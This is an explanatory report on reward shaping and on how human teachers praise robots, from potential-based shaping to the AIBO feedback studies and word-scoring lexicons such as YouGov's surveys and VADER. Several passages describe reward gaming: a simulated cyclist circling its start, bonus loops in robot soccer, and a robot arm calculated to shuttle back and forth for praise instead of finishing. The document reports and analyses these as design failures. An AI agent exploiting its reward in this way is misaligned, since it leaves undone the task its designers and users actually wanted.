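Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of roughly the same size. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses and penalties add up to γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀), because the potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the total is −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. In a continuing task with discounting, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the result is the same. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy cannot change.

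*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the alternative with a bicycle on a short track. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to each of the three forward moves before the one that reaches the goal. Each of those moves now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1. Without discounting, the bicycle gets the most reward by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal. Klassen fixes the problem by giving the four positions and the goal potentials of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9. The same forward moves still give 2, but a backward move between those positions gives −4, so going forward and back loses 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

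In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer, where repeated bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the best policy in a continuing task, because it fits the formula with φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In an episodic task, the final state must have potential 0, so the reward for the last step would have to rise by c/(1 − γ) instead of c. For example, with γ at 0.9, a designer who added 11 to every earlier reward would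 have to add 110 to the last one to keep the best policy unchanged.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives the bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives no bonuses but takes its initial estimates of Q from the potentials. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state would be the best return obtainable from it. The agent would then not need to look ahead, because the best action in every state would receive an average reward of 0 and any other action would receive less.

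This protection is useful only when the task has a reward of its own. If praise is the only source of reward and takes exactly this form, every policy has the same return, −φ(s₀), so the praise gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another and cannot communicate a goal.

### Whether praise that is correct on average is enough

León and colleagues relied on the 2010 voice-training paper for their claim that noisy spoken rewards still lead to an adequate policy if they are correct on average. The point about averages is sound because Q-learning changes its estimates a little at a time, so random errors tend to cancel out and only the expected reward for each action in each state matters in the long run. Suppose the speech recogniser turned one "bien" in five into "mal", and one "mal" in five into "bien". The average value of a "bien" would fall from 10 to 6, and that of a "mal"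 would rise from −10 to −6. The noise would weaken both words by the same proportion relative to the task's reward.

A teacher who praises only good moves can still change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues' guarantee that the best policy stays the same applies only if the average reward she gives for each move equals a difference in potentials. Apart from discounting, the agent must lose by moving away from the goal whatever it gained by approaching it. A fixed bonus for each "good" doesn't meet this condition if the teacher says nothing when the agent retreats.

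The values used for the robot arm show how much this can matter. Suppose the arm is one step from its target. It can finish and collect 100, or it can step back at a cost of 1 while the teacher says nothing, then step forward again and earn praise worth p, less 1 for the step. If it repeats this for ever with γ at 0.9, the return is

[−1 + 0.9(p − 1)] / (1 − 0.81)

If "good" is worth 10, this comes to about 37, so the arm should finish. If "excellent" is worth 50, it comes to about 227, and the arm should never finish, even if the teacher would say the word for "goal" when it arrives, which is worth another 100. The arm should no longer finish once the praise is worth more than about 23, or 44 if she would say "goal". In the published table, "good" is below both thresholds and "excellent" is above both, though either word would be a correct response to a step towards the target.

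No teacher would keep this up forever, although Knox and Stone found that loops of positive reward caused problems in experiments with people. A teacher who says "bad" at every retreat would also nearly meet the condition, because the table gives "good" and "bad" equal and opposite values. With γ at 0.9, a "good" worth 10 requires a "bad" of about −11 on the step back, and the table gives −10. The table's symmetry therefore helps only if the teacher comments as reliably on steps back as on steps forward.

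Later practice without praise can still correct estimates that early remarks inflated, whether or not the praise was correct on average, provided the arm keeps trying every action in every state often enough. The claim holds only if the praise has the structure of a potential or the arm practices long enough without praise, and being correct on average guarantees neither.

Changing standards need not be a problem in themselves. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that vary over time. A designer could use this by treating some remarks as judgements of where the agent is. If the teacher says "good" when the robot reaches the doorway, the program could raise the doorway's potential, so that the robot gains reward on entering and loses it on leaving. This suits remarks about places better than remarks about actions, because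 praise for braking gently in a corridor, for example, is hard to express as a property of the corridor.

### When the table makes no difference

For a one-step choice with a predictable outcome, only the order of the numbers matters. If one action always earns "excellent" and another always earns "good", the agent picks the first under any table that ranks the words correctly. The same holds for TAMER, which chooses the action with the highest predicted signal, if the teacher always uses the same word for the same action. If she calls the same turn "excellent" one day and "bad" the next, the program has to average her remarks, and the distances between the numbers matter too.

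Longer routes can also be compared safely if they have the same number of steps and one earns at least as good a word at each step. That route scores at least as high under any table that preserves the order of the words.

The table also makes no difference when the task's own reward is large enough. Suppose praise can add or subtract at most M at each step. The praise earned by two policies can then differ by at most 2M/(1 − γ). If the best policy for the task earns more task reward than every other policy by a margin larger than this, it remains the best whatever the teacher says. With M at 50 and γ at 0.9, the bound is 1,000, ten times what the robot arm earned for reaching its goal, so the task's reward in that system was not large enough to guarantee the result by itself. Few teachers say "excellent" or "terrible" after every step, so the real influence of praise would be much smaller.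 If the teacher speaks only once in an episode, the bound falls to 100.

### Effects on the speed of learning

Changes that leave the best policy alone can still affect how soon an agent finds it. Suppose an agent starts with every estimate at 0 and always picks the action with the highest one. If the first action it tries earns "good", worth 10, the agent may repeat that action indefinitely and never discover that another earns "excellent", worth 50. In a one-step task, subtracting 60 from every reward leaves the best action unchanged, but "good" is now worth −50 and "excellent" −10. The estimate for each action the agent tries therefore falls below the 0 of the untried ones, so the agent moves on to those and is far more likely to find the best action.

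*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports this effect in a small grid world. Shifting the rewards downwards helped Q-learning reach the goal much sooner, and worked better than a standard method that encourages exploration by counting visits. An upward shift instead makes the agent's initial estimates too low, which is useful for keeping it close to actions it already knows to be good. The paper states that a constant shift does not affect the best policy, which is true of continuing tasks but not always of tasks whose episodes can differ in length, as the two routes show.

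Adding a constant to every reward can also make learning harder. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward in a continuing task raises every return by 100 but doesn't change the small differences between actions. The agent then has to estimate these larger returns accurately enough to detect those differences.

Even multiplying every reward by the same number can change how an agent behaves. Some agents choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on how much better each action looks. Under one common rule, if one of two actions looks better by 1, the agent chooses it 73 per cent of the time. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10 and leaves the rule's settings alone, the figure rises to more than 99.99 per cent, and the agent almost stops exploring. Skalse and colleagues therefore do not count multiplication among the changes that preserve this kind of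 policy. For agents that learn by adjusting a neural network, larger rewards can also mean larger adjustments, and *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration* limits its claim about one such method to cases where the designer reduces the learning rate to match. Lessons with a human teacher are often short, so an agent may stop learning well before it reaches the best policy. Multiplying every value in the table by ten can then change the behaviour it ends up with.

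## How people praise robots: differences between people, tasks, robots and languages

The calculations so far assume that a teacher makes one remark after a step and picks it from a short list such as "bad", "good" and "excellent". Researchers who recorded people training robots found that few teachers talk like this. Teachers repeat themselves, pat the robot, thank it, say its name sharply and use phrases that a designer is unlikely to have listed.

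### Ten teachers and a robot dog

*Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks* (Austermann and Yamada, 2009) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how people praise robots. Austermann and Yamada asked five women and five men in Tokyo to train AIBO, Sony's dog-shaped robot, in Japanese. All ten were graduate students or employees of a research institute, and only two had used an entertainment robot before.

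Three of the four tasks were games on a large screen in front of the robot. In picture matching, AIBO had to choose which of six images matched a sample. In Pairs, it turned over two cards at a time, looking for matching pictures, and in Connect Four it played against a computer. The fourth task was ordinary dog training, with commands such as "left" and "sit down". Participants could speak, gesture or touch sensors on the robot's head and back, but in Pairs and Connect Four they could only judge moves, not suggest them.

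The participants thought they were teaching AIBO the games, but it understood nothing they said. It was already programmed to tell good moves from bad, and it made some bad ones on purpose so that participants would criticize it. Austermann explains in *Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction* (2010) that people who know a robot is learning to understand their feedback may speak slowly or repeat simple sentences to help it.

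In about five and a half hours of recordings, the participants gave 2,409 feedback signals. Speech made up 78.4 per cent of them, touch 20.9 per cent and gestures 0.7 per cent. The share of speech ranged from 52 to 98 per cent across participants, so a program that processed only speech would have missed almost half of one participant's feedback.

People differed more in how they praised than in how they criticised. "Chigau" ("wrong") was the favourite criticism of eight of the ten participants and came second or third for the other two. No praise phrase was among the six most frequent for all ten, and on average a participant shared their favourite praise with only one other. A conversion table based on one teacher's favourite praise would therefore miss most other teachers' favourites, but an entry for "chigau" would cover a good deal of everyone's criticism.

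Each person used 12.3 different expressions of praise on average, and 13.4 of criticism. One participant used a single phrase for each, while another used 30 for praise and 28 for criticism. Still, people used their favourite phrase for 55.6 per cent of their spoken feedback, and their six most frequent ones for 88.7 per cent. A program that adapts to one teacher needs to recognise only a few phrases, but these differ from teacher to teacher.

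This variety is a problem for a table that gives different phrases different values. In picture matching and Pairs, a choice is either right or wrong, so a teacher with a dozen phrases of praise was probably not distinguishing a dozen degrees of success. She may have been especially pleased with a pair that took a long time to find, or she may just have wanted a change from "good". Austermann and Yamada recorded what people said but did not ask how much approval they meant. If a teacher changes her phrase for variety and the table turns that into a jump from 10 to 50, the change in reward is noise. This noise averages out over many repetitions, but a person may not have the patience to provide them. The teacher who had only one phrase of praise presents the opposite problem, because the table gives the same value to everything she likes.

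### Several remarks about one move

While AIBO waited for a response, participants gave an average of 3.43 signals per action, usually one touch and one to four remarks. Austermann and Yamada counted each repetition of a phrase as a new signal but continuous patting as one signal. A designer who looks up each remark's reward in a table has to decide whether to count three compliments for the same action as three rewards.

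Cobot and COACH both summed successive signals. With the values used for the robot arm, summing could make a harmless table of reward values harmful. In the earlier example, if each step towards the target earns praise worth more than about 23, the arm should go back and forth for praise instead of finishing. One "good" is worth 10, so the table is safe with a teacher who says it once per step, but a teacher who says it three times gives 30, which is above that threshold.

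Summing repeated remarks makes some sense, because "good, good, good" probably expresses more approval than one "good", and a teacher with few phrases may have no other verbal way to show degree. But the number of remarks also depends on how the robot behaves while it waits. AIBO wagged its tail and moved its head to prompt feedback, then responded only after five seconds without speech or touch, so each additional "good" during the pause delayed its response. People may have made some of the extra remarks to get a reaction.

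Austermann's program treated everything between a move and the robot's response as one piece of feedback, either positive or negative. This is a sensible default, but it discards whatever a teacher meant by repeating herself. If she makes the same number of remarks after every action, summing the remarks only multiplies her feedback by a constant, which doesn't change the best policy when she is the only source of reward. Summing is riskier when the number of remarks varies for reasons unrelated to the action, or when the task has its own reward.

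The figure of 3.43 also leaves out anything people said while the robot was still moving, which may have been quite a lot. In *How people talk when teaching a robot* (2009), Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues observed unscripted lessons with a robotic dinosaur that chose toy buildings to knock down, and found that people commented without waiting for it to complete an action. If a teacher says "no, no" when the dinosaur has just knocked down a red building and is turning towards a blue one, a program that applies each remark to the last completed action would penalise knocking down the red building.

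Kim and colleagues also found that what people said varied with how well the robot had done so far. This may be because teachers raise their standards as an agent improves, as Knox and Stone conjectured. Teachers could also respond to the robot's history in other ways, such as by praising it more warmly when it finally succeeds after several failures. In both cases, the same action gets different feedback at different times.

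### Teachers who were told what to say

A designer might try to avoid the problem of varied vocabulary by agreeing on the signals in advance. Austermann tried this in a pilot study with four male graduate students, who directed an AIBO to push coloured bricks onto sheets of paper of the same or a different colour. A person operated the robot by remote control and made it commit some errors. In one condition, participants had to touch the robot's head for praise and its back for criticism. In another, they chose their own signals, recorded them beforehand and promised to keep to them. In a third, they could respond however they liked.

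None of the four kept to the agreed signals. They gave feedback 92 times in the two restricted conditions and used the agreed signal alone in 42 cases. In 35 cases they added something, often a spoken "very good" on top of a touch, and in 15 they replaced the agreed signal with another. A program that recognised only the agreed signals would have missed those 15 responses altogether.

The restrictions also made people respond less. When they could respond freely, they gave feedback on 47.9 per cent of the robot's good actions and 96.4 per cent of its bad ones. When they could only use touch, they gave feedback on 34.7 and 80.5 per cent. Four people are too few for reliable percentages, but the gap between good and bad actions is large. In the free condition, people were about 14 times as likely to give no feedback on a good action as on a bad one.

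For these teachers, silence usually meant that things were going well. A program that counts silence as 0, "good" as 10 and "bad" as −10 would give a good action about 4.8 on average and a bad one about −9.6, assuming at most one remark per action. It would rank good actions above bad ones, but would undervalue good actions that the teacher saw no need to mention. The participants always praised the delivery of the correct brick to the correct place, so the good actions they left unpraised were intermediate steps, such as picking up the brick. Two participants said that they wouldn't want to reward a real robot for just doing its job. In her later studies, Austermann told participants that they were teaching the robot, partly to make them more comfortable giving feedback.

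### Moves that are hard to judge

In most of the AIBO tasks, a participant could see at once whether a move was right. In Connect Four, a good move depends on what the opponent can do next, and participants were often unsure. Their feedback became sparse and sometimes incorrect, and they used tentative phrases such as "amari yokunai" ("not really good"), "ii kana?" ("is this good?") and "ii deshou" ("good, isn't it"). Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they always knew which instruction or reward to give. The rating was 3.1 for Connect Four and 3.9 to 4.1 for the other tasks.

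People's preferred phrases were otherwise fairly stable. Four of the ten people had the same favourite praise in all four tasks, and five had the same favourite criticism. When a favourite changed, it was usually in Connect Four. A table fitted to a teacher in an easy game might therefore work in another easy game but fail when she has to judge something difficult.

The question "is this good?" is hard to turn into a number because it suggests that the teacher hasn't reached a judgement, whereas "fine" suggests that she has judged the move acceptable. If a table gave both remarks a small positive value, the robot would learn that a brilliant move its teacher didn't understand was about as good as a mediocre move she understood. A program could instead record that it received no usable judgement, or give the question less influence on its estimate.

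### "Thank you" and "well done"

The robot's appearance also affects what people say to it. *Users' Interaction with a Pet-Robot and a Humanoid* (Austermann, Yamada and colleagues, 2010) compared AIBO with a child-sized humanoid robot. Sixteen employees of the Honda Research Institute Japan each spent about 45 minutes with one robot, ten with the humanoid and six with AIBO. They taught it the names of objects and asked it to do household jobs in a living room shown on a screen, such as bringing a coffee or switching on a light. The robot carried out some commands correctly and others incorrectly, and the participants responded. Both robots spoke the same synthesised phrases, made similar gestures and simulated learning at the same rate.

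| Feedback | Example | Humanoid | Pet robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | "Thank you" | 52.8% | 24.8% | p = 0.026 |
| Comment on performance | "Well done" | 38.4% | 70.0% | p = 0.016 |
| Explanation | "That is not a toy car, it is a ball" | 11.1% | 3.6% | Not significant |

The use of touch differed even more sharply between the robots. Five of the six people with AIBO used touch as a reward, but only one of the ten with the humanoid did. Austermann and colleagues suggest that people drew on their experience with real dogs. The way people phrased commands did not differ significantly between the robots.

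These results are only suggestive. A strict statistical correction for comparing three types of feedback would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the difference in performance comments narrowly meets that threshold. People also varied a great deal. For AIBO, the standard deviation of personal feedback was 27.4 percentage points, which was larger than the average. The participants were also more familiar with the humanoid than with AIBO, because they worked for Honda, which had developed the humanoid.

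If the pattern holds, though, a table that lists only words such as "good" and "wrong" would miss about half of what people say to a humanoid. It is less obvious what value to give "thank you". A designer could treat it like "good", since it is clearly positive, but people often thank someone for doing a job without meaning to assess how well they did it. A person might thank a robot for a cup of coffee even if it spilled a little on the way. On this reading, "thank you" is closer to the Mexican group's "objetivo", which meant that the robot had reached the goal, than to their "excelente". A designer could then use it to mark a job as finished and rely on other remarks to judge how the robot did it. The participants' thanks usually followed a correctly completed command, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these readings.

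Leaving "thank you" out of the table could also distort learning over time. In her thesis, Austermann reports that the share of feedback to the humanoid that was personal rose from 34.9 per cent in the first five minutes of giving commands to 61.9 per cent in the last five. The evidence for an increase was weak (p = 0.091 for the first five minutes compared with the whole phase). But if teachers move from "well done" to "thank you" as a robot improves, and the program gives thanks a value of 0, the robot's reward for the same correct action will fall even though its teacher is just as satisfied.

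All these lessons took place by 2010, and Sony discontinued AIBO in 2006. People who have since become used to speaking to software that answers in full sentences may teach a robot differently, perhaps by explaining more and patting its head less.

### Tone of voice

Some feedback contains no evaluative word. When AIBO made a mistake, participants sometimes repeated the previous command more sternly. They also said the robot's name, which could be praise or criticism depending on the tone. A transcript would show only the command or the name, so a conversion table would give it no value or the wrong one.

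Prosody, which includes the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech, can help a program distinguish praise from criticism. A program that Austermann and Yamada trained separately for each participant did so with 84.3 per cent accuracy from prosody alone and 83.5 per cent from words alone. Combining both with touch raised accuracy to 96.0 per cent. Breazeal and Aryananda (2002) had earlier enabled Kismet, a robot they modelled on the social abilities of an infant, to recognise the emotional intent of speech directed at it.

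Prosody might also show how strongly a teacher approves, so an enthusiastic "good" could deserve a higher reward than a flat "excellent". Kim and colleagues found that people used intensely emotional vocalisations with the dinosaur without being told to. But the accuracy figures for AIBO cover only valence, and participants didn't say how strong they meant each remark to be, so there was no way to check a measurement of intensity.

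People may also speak to a robot in an unusual voice, whatever they think of the robot. *Robot-directed speech* (Kriz, Anderson and Trafton, 2010) compared how first-time users spoke to a robot and to a person. According to Austermann and colleagues' summary, participants spoke to the robot more loudly, at a higher pitch and with exaggerated articulation, but not in simpler sentences. Earlier research that Austermann drew on associates high pitch with approval and loudness with disapproval. A program that learned these cues from conversations between people could therefore misread a teacher who was only trying to be understood.

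### Praise in points

In *The carrot and the stick* (Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter, 2008), people gave feedback in points instead of words, which separates how often they praised from how strongly. Twenty-five students played a game in which they and a partner named or counted objects in pictures. The partner was either a person or AIBO and made errors on 20 or 40 per cent of the pictures. After each correct answer from the partner, the student could give plus points and choose how many, and after each wrong answer they could give minus points.

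Students praised AIBO more often than the human partner (p = 0.014), but the number of points they gave did not differ significantly. They punished both about equally. They were also more satisfied with AIBO's performance, although both partners had the same error rates, and they underestimated how often they had praised it compared with the person. Bartneck and colleagues think the students had expected little of AIBO and were pleasantly surprised. *Well done, Robot!* (Reichenbach, Bartneck and Carpenter, 2006) had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

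Only five of the 25 students believed they had played with a real robot. In an earlier study in the 2008 article, 12 people saw photographs of three robots, and the study also included human and computer partners. Only one of the 12 believed a robot was playing, and the overall differences in praise and punishment were not significant. The results may therefore reflect how people treat something labelled as a robot more than how they would treat a robot that was learning from them.

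Still, more praise with unchanged criticism can change which policy is best for a learning agent. If people praise a robot twice as often as they would praise a person, but criticise both equally often, the effect on the robot's total reward is much like doubling the value of "good" and leaving "bad" unchanged. The extra praise may fade as people learn what the robot can do, but the study did not follow anyone for long enough to show whether it does.

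Bartneck and colleagues conclude that robots that adapt to their users should attend more to praise than to punishment, because praise responds more to the gap between expectation and performance. The same result could support the opposite advice for a designer who wants to measure performance. If praise depends on what the teacher expected and punishment does not, punishment indicates more reliably how many mistakes the robot made.

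### Praise in three languages

People may also differ in how strongly they word the same opinion. Fischer and Depka Prondzinska (2020), in *Experimental Contrastive Pragmatics Using Robots*, studied this in Danish, German and Polish. Speakers in their study gave feedback to other people, and a robot read it out only later. In each country, three interviewers each described two business ideas to two friends or relatives, for a total of six speakers per language. The speakers generally praised one idea, a company that brought people together to share meals, and generally criticized the other, a shop for cats' clothes.

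The German speakers often toned down their praise and sometimes strengthened their criticism. The Polish speakers did the reverse. The Danish speakers always softened criticism, but they sometimes strengthened praise and sometimes softened it. The researchers' English examples of praise are "The task was done pretty well" for the German style and "You have done great" for the Polish.

There were only six speakers per language and no separate measure of how much each person liked the ideas, so the German speakers may simply have liked the meal-sharing company less. But if the difference is in style, translating a conversion table word for word would be a mistake. A table that gave "pretty well" 10 and "great" 50 would give a robot five times as much reward for pleasing a Polish teacher as for pleasing a German one equally. A robot that learned from both would then favour the Polish teacher's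 preferences.

Fischer and Depka Prondzinska next made videos of a small humanoid robot giving English feedback in the three styles, and collected 236 sets of ratings from Danes, Germans and Poles. Poles rated the Polish style of praise as more motivating than the other groups did, but Danes found the Danish style less motivating than Germans did. These ratings measure how listeners receive praise, which may differ from how much approval the speaker meant. A designer who asks native speakers how warm a phrase sounds could therefore misjudge what a teacher means by it.

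## Surveys that ask what number a word is worth

A designer who doesn't want to invent values for "good" and "excellent" could ask many people how positive each word sounds and use the average answers. Pollsters, psychologists and computer scientists have collected such scores, though not for training robots.

### The YouGov surveys

In 2018 the polling company YouGov asked people in Britain and the United States to score words of approval and disapproval from 0 ("very negative") to 10 ("very positive"). Each respondent saw a selection, and the results covered 40 words and short phrases. *How good is "good"?* (Smith, 2018) describes the British answers, and a companion YouGov article describes the American ones.

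| Word | Average in Britain | Average in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| "perfect" | 9.16 | 8.75 |
| "outstanding" | 9.11 | 8.59 |
| "excellent" | 8.95 | 8.67 |
| "average" | 5.09 | 5.43 |
| "mediocre" | 4.29 | 4.28 |
| "very bad" | 1.76 | 2.22 |
| "terrible" | 1.75 | 2.23 |
| "appalling" | 1.34 | 2.64 |
| "abysmal" | 1.21 | 2.55 |

In Britain "good" averaged 6.92 and "bad" 2.60. The words closest to "marvellous" are probably "outstanding" and "brilliant", which averaged 8.58 in the United States. The strongest words of praise have very similar scores. The British averages for "excellent" and "perfect" differ by only 0.21, about a tenth of the gap between "good" and "excellent", so a designer has little reason to reward "perfect" differently from "excellent".

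"Bad" averaged 2.60, almost half a point further from the midpoint of 5 than "good". Smith found the same imbalance when people scored the two words with "pretty", "really" or "very" in front, but "above average" (6.62) and "below average" (3.38) were equally far from the midpoint. The Mexican group's table, which sets "good" at 10 and "bad" at −10, therefore gives "bad" a milder score than British respondents would. If their averages were rescaled so that 5 became zero and "good" became 10, "bad" would be −12.5.

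Respondents also disagree more than the averages show. "Average" and "not bad" have nearly the same British mean, 5.09 and 5.13, but 66 per cent of respondents scored "average" at exactly 5, while only 33 per cent gave "not bad" that score. A table that scores "not bad" as a neutral 5 would therefore be close to the British mean but wrong for two thirds of the respondents. Even "average" got a 5 from only 55 per cent of Americans.

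Britons scored 28 of the 31 milder and negative words lower than Americans did, but they scored eight of the nine most positive words higher. Their averages covered more of the scale, from 1.21 to 9.16, compared with 2.22 to 8.75 for Americans. This could mean that strong words have stronger meanings in Britain, or only that Britons are more willing to pick numbers near the ends of the scale. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it collected only the respondents' own numbers.

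The two countries also order the words differently, so stretching the American scale wouldn't make their ratings agree. Britons rate "abysmal" as the worst word, but Americans rate "very bad" and "terrible" lower. Some Americans may not have been sure what "abysmal" meant. A teacher's listeners could be similarly unsure of a word in any language, which makes the order of rare words less certain than that of common ones.

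### Where zero falls

If 5 counts as zero, British respondents put "good" at 1.92 and "excellent" at 3.95, a ratio of about 2 to 1. That is well below the 5 to 1 of the Mexican table and the 4 to 1 of COACH's two praise signals. But the ratio depends on the choice of zero, and nobody asked the respondents which score should earn a robot nothing. For a zero at z, the ratio is

(8.95 − z)/(6.92 − z)

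which rises as z approaches the score for "good".

| Score treated as zero | "Excellent" divided by "good" | "Excellent" if "good" is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the bottom of the scale | 1.29 | 12.9 |
| 5, the midpoint | 2.06 | 20.6 |
| 5.51, the average for "OK" | 2.44 | 24.4 |
| 6.24 | 4 | 40 |
| 6.41 | 5 | 50 |

Several of these could reasonably serve as zero. The midpoint is the obvious choice, but a teacher who says "OK" may mean that the robot has done nothing worth rewarding. A demanding teacher might set zero higher still, so that only clearly good work is rewarded.

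Setting zero at the rating for "OK" (5.51) instead of the scale's midpoint (5) would be enough to change the best policy for the robot arm of León and colleagues. If the teacher praises only the arm's forward steps, the best policy should no longer finish the task once that praise is worth more than about 23. With "good" set to 10, "excellent" is worth less than 23 if the midpoint is zero, but more than 23 if "OK" is zero.

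One way to find a zero would be to ask people about trade-offs, such as how many "goods" are worth one "excellent". If they said two, zero would be at 4.89, and if they said three, at 5.91. English speakers say that one thing is "twice as good" as another, but hardly ever "1.38 times as good", so they could probably answer only in round numbers.

But the choice of zero explains only part of the difference from the published tables. In the Mexican table, the step from "good" to "excellent" is twice as large as the step from "bad" to "good". In the British averages, it is less than half as large as the step from "bad" to "good", and moving the zero changes neither step. In the earlier example, a bold action earns either "excellent" or "bad". With the Mexican values, that action is better than a certain "good" if the chance of "excellent" is above one third. With the British averages, the chance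 must be above 68 per cent, wherever zero is. The route with three "goods" also beats the one with an "excellent" and a "bad" for any zero up to 9.21, which is higher than the score for "perfect".

This doesn't prove that the Mexican group chose badly, because the survey's scale stops at 10. If 5 counts as zero and "good" scores 6.92, "excellent" would have to score 14.6 to be worth five times as much. The highest ratio possible was 2.6. Someone who thinks "excellent" is far above "good" can give it at most 10, and many people avoid the ends of a scale. The strongest words may therefore have scored closer together than respondents think they are. Stevens's doubt about treating ordered numbers as evenly spaced applies to the respondents' numbers as much as to a designer's.

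### Distances from disagreement

Psychologists were looking for a sounder way to set the distances between words on a scale long before YouGov's surveys. Mosier's *A psychometric study of meaning* (1941) was an early attempt to measure the meaning of words, and in 1955 Lyle Jones and L. L. Thurstone scaled phrases that express how much someone likes something. Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that some colleagues had shuddered at his claim that attitudes could be measured, and he admitted that the work was still crude and exploratory.

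One method from this period, called successive intervals, estimates the sizes of the steps on a rating scale instead of assuming that they are equal. People sort words into ordered categories, and the analyst assumes that their reactions to each word follow a bell curve and uses the proportions in each category to locate the boundaries. Suppose half of the respondents put "good" below one boundary, and only 16 per cent put "excellent" below it. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the boundary is at the average for "good" and one standard deviation below the average for "excellent", so the two words are 1 apart. If only 2.3 per cent put "excellent" below the boundary, they are 2 apart.

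The unit of distance here is how much people disagree. That removes the ceiling at 10, because a word that nearly everyone places in the top category can still lie far above it. But the distances depend on assuming a bell curve, which Bond and Lang criticised in happiness research. There is also no obvious reason why a robot should get twice as much extra reward because fewer people confuse two words. And the method still doesn't determine a zero.

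Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* offers word lists scored by best–worst scaling, a newer technique that doesn't use rating scales. People see a few words at a time and pick the most and the least positive. A word's score is commonly the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. Because people never choose a number, they can't fall into the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. However, if everyone agreed on the order, a word's score would depend only on which other words it appeared with. Adding ten words between "good" and "excellent" would push their scores further apart, even though neither word's meaning had changed.

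### Adverbs as multipliers

Teachers don't use only single words. They say "very good" and "not quite right", and a designer can't ask people to score every combination. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, looked for a "law of word mixture" that would predict the score of a phrase from its parts. The title of a later article, Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, summarises the idea. If s is the adjective's score, K the neutral point and c the adverb's multiplier, the score of the phrase is

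x = K + c(s − K)

An adverb with c above 1, such as "very", makes a positive adjective more positive and a negative adjective more negative. An adverb with c below 1, such as "slightly", moves either kind closer to neutral.

The British averages give a worked example. With K at 5, "bad" is 2.40 below neutral and "very bad" is 3.24 below, so c for "very" is 3.24/2.40, or 1.35. Applying the same multiplier to "good" gives

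5 + 1.35 × 1.92 = 7.59

for "very good". This fits Smith's observation that "very good" falls short of the mirror image of "very bad", which would be 8.24, but that is a weak test, since many other rules would predict the same.

The formula could also help with the missing zero. An adjective at the neutral point would keep its score whatever adverb came before it, because c would be multiplying 0. If people score many adjectives with and without "very", the analyst can look for the point at which "very" makes no difference instead of picking K beforehand. But a word that is neutral in the language doesn't necessarily correspond to zero reward, since a teacher may well want an average turn to count against the robot.

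Cliff's law doesn't cover every adverb, and he didn't expect it to. His 1955 memorandum proposes defining the class of words the law applies to as those that follow it. This is a reasonable way to find a regular part of the language, but good results within the class are little evidence that an untested adverb will follow the law. Cliff (1960), in *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups*, extended the work to other countries and concluded only that the approach might help in comparing languages. Nouwen (2024), in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, shows that an adverb's own evaluative meaning also matters, since negative words often become strong intensifiers, as in "horribly warm". A program that added up the scores of separate words would score "terribly good" as mixed feedback, even though the teacher meant it as strong praise.

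### The VADER lexicon

VADER is a free program that estimates how positive or negative a text is, using a scored list of about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. To build the list, Hutto and Gilbert (*VADER*, 2014) paid online workers to score more than 9,000 candidates from −4 ("extremely negative") to 4 ("extremely positive"), with 0 for neutral, and collected ten ratings of each. They kept an item if its average was not zero and its standard deviation was below 2.5. "Okay" averaged 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Kelber's lesson on the program lists "awesome" at 3.1, the same as "great".

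Unlike YouGov, Hutto and Gilbert labelled zero as neutral on their scale. Measured from that zero, "great" is worth 1.6 times as much as "good", again far less than 4 or 5 times as much. The ceiling limits the ratio here too, since no word can score more than 4, which is about 2.1 times the score for "good".

The two sources disagree about how praise and criticism compare. Kelber lists "awful" at −2.0, so in VADER one "good" almost cancels one "awful". In the British survey, with 5 treated as zero, "awful" is at −3.28, and it would take about 1.7 "goods" to cancel it. The samples, scales and instructions all differed, so it is hard to tell which caused the disagreement. A designer's choice of list would noticeably change how much criticism counts relative to praise.

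Hutto and Gilbert's instructions and pay rules limit what their ratings can show about individual teachers. They asked workers to choose the score that "most other people" would choose, because in pilot tests this narrowed the spread of answers without changing the average much. They doubled the pay for a batch of 25 items if a worker came close to the group's average on at least 20, and they threw out a whole batch if the worker strayed too far on three of its five check items. These are sensible ways to get a stable average from ten people, but they discourage a worker from reporting that "good" sounds lukewarm to her, so the remaining spread is a poor guide to how much people differ.

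The published file keeps some of that spread. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, it contains each item's standard deviation and all ten raw ratings, but the program uses only the average. That loses little for "love", which eight raters scored 3 and two scored 4. It loses more for the emoticon }:), a smile with horns, which averages 0.4 although three of the ten raters gave it a negative score. The average is also uncertain because there are only ten raters. For an item with a standard deviation close to the limit of 2.5, the standard error would be about 0.8, two thirds of the gap between "good" and "great".

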